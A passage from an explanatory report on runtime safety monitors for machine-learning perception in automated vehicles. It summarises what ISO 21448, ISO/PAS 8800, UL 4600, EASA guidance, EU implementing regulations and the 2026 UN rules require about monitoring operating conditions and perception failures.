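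Schotschneider and colleagues note that adding an external monitor to an existing model leaves the perception network unmodified, which preserves the network's certification. The monitor's alarms can also show when a safety case needs revision. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that predicts the safety risk of a model's output. When the predicted risk is high, the paper recommends considering the effect on the safety case as well as switching to a fallback.

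### What standards and regulations require

The main safety standards for automated driving leave the choice of monitor to the manufacturer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working detector missing a pedestrian. It calls for manufacturers to look for conditions that trigger such hazards and reduce the risk, but it doesn't prescribe a novelty detector or a failure predictor. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, but it doesn't set a required recall score either. Before it was published, Bondavalli (2024) listed questions about it, including which safety metrics to measure and what numerical criteria to apply.

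UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in use. These indicators most closely match the performance monitor's claim, although a company could also track how often a novelty detector or failure predictor raises an alarm. EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation treats monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs as separate tasks, so a check for familiar input would not by itself cover both.

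European Union law is most explicit about operating conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its ODD, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings and type of road. The vehicle must respond when a condition no longer holds, be able to anticipate leaving the ODD, and come to a safe stop when it reaches a boundary.

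This is a duty to monitor the ODD, and a novelty detector alone doesn't fulfil it, because unfamiliar frames can lie inside the ODD and familiar ones outside it. If a manufacturer defined its ODD as "wherever the novelty detector raises no alarm", the vehicle would apparently have to stop at every false alarm.

The regulation is less clear about perception errors. The vehicle must diagnose its own faults, evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task, and detect "malfunctioning behaviour", which includes a component's unintended behaviour. A missed pedestrian might count as unintended behaviour. But the regulation also lists missed detections among the hazards that occur without a system fault, and for these the manufacturer must show that it considered the risk during design and development. A failure predictor could help meet either duty, but the regulation doesn't specifically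 require one or set a minimum recall. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds requirements for automated parking at up to 30 km/h and leaves these duties unchanged.

The United Nations adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026. They are due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. A draft quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) required manufacturers to describe the ODD in detail, including its geographic limits, roads, weather and lighting. It also required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects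 and events. This second requirement sets a standard for perception but doesn't specify how the vehicle should detect when perception fails to meet it.

The drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Under such rules, a manufacturer has considerable freedom to choose its monitor but must justify the claim it makes about it. An assessor could reasonably ask how many independent failures support a stated recall, and whether they came from the version of the perception model now on the road.
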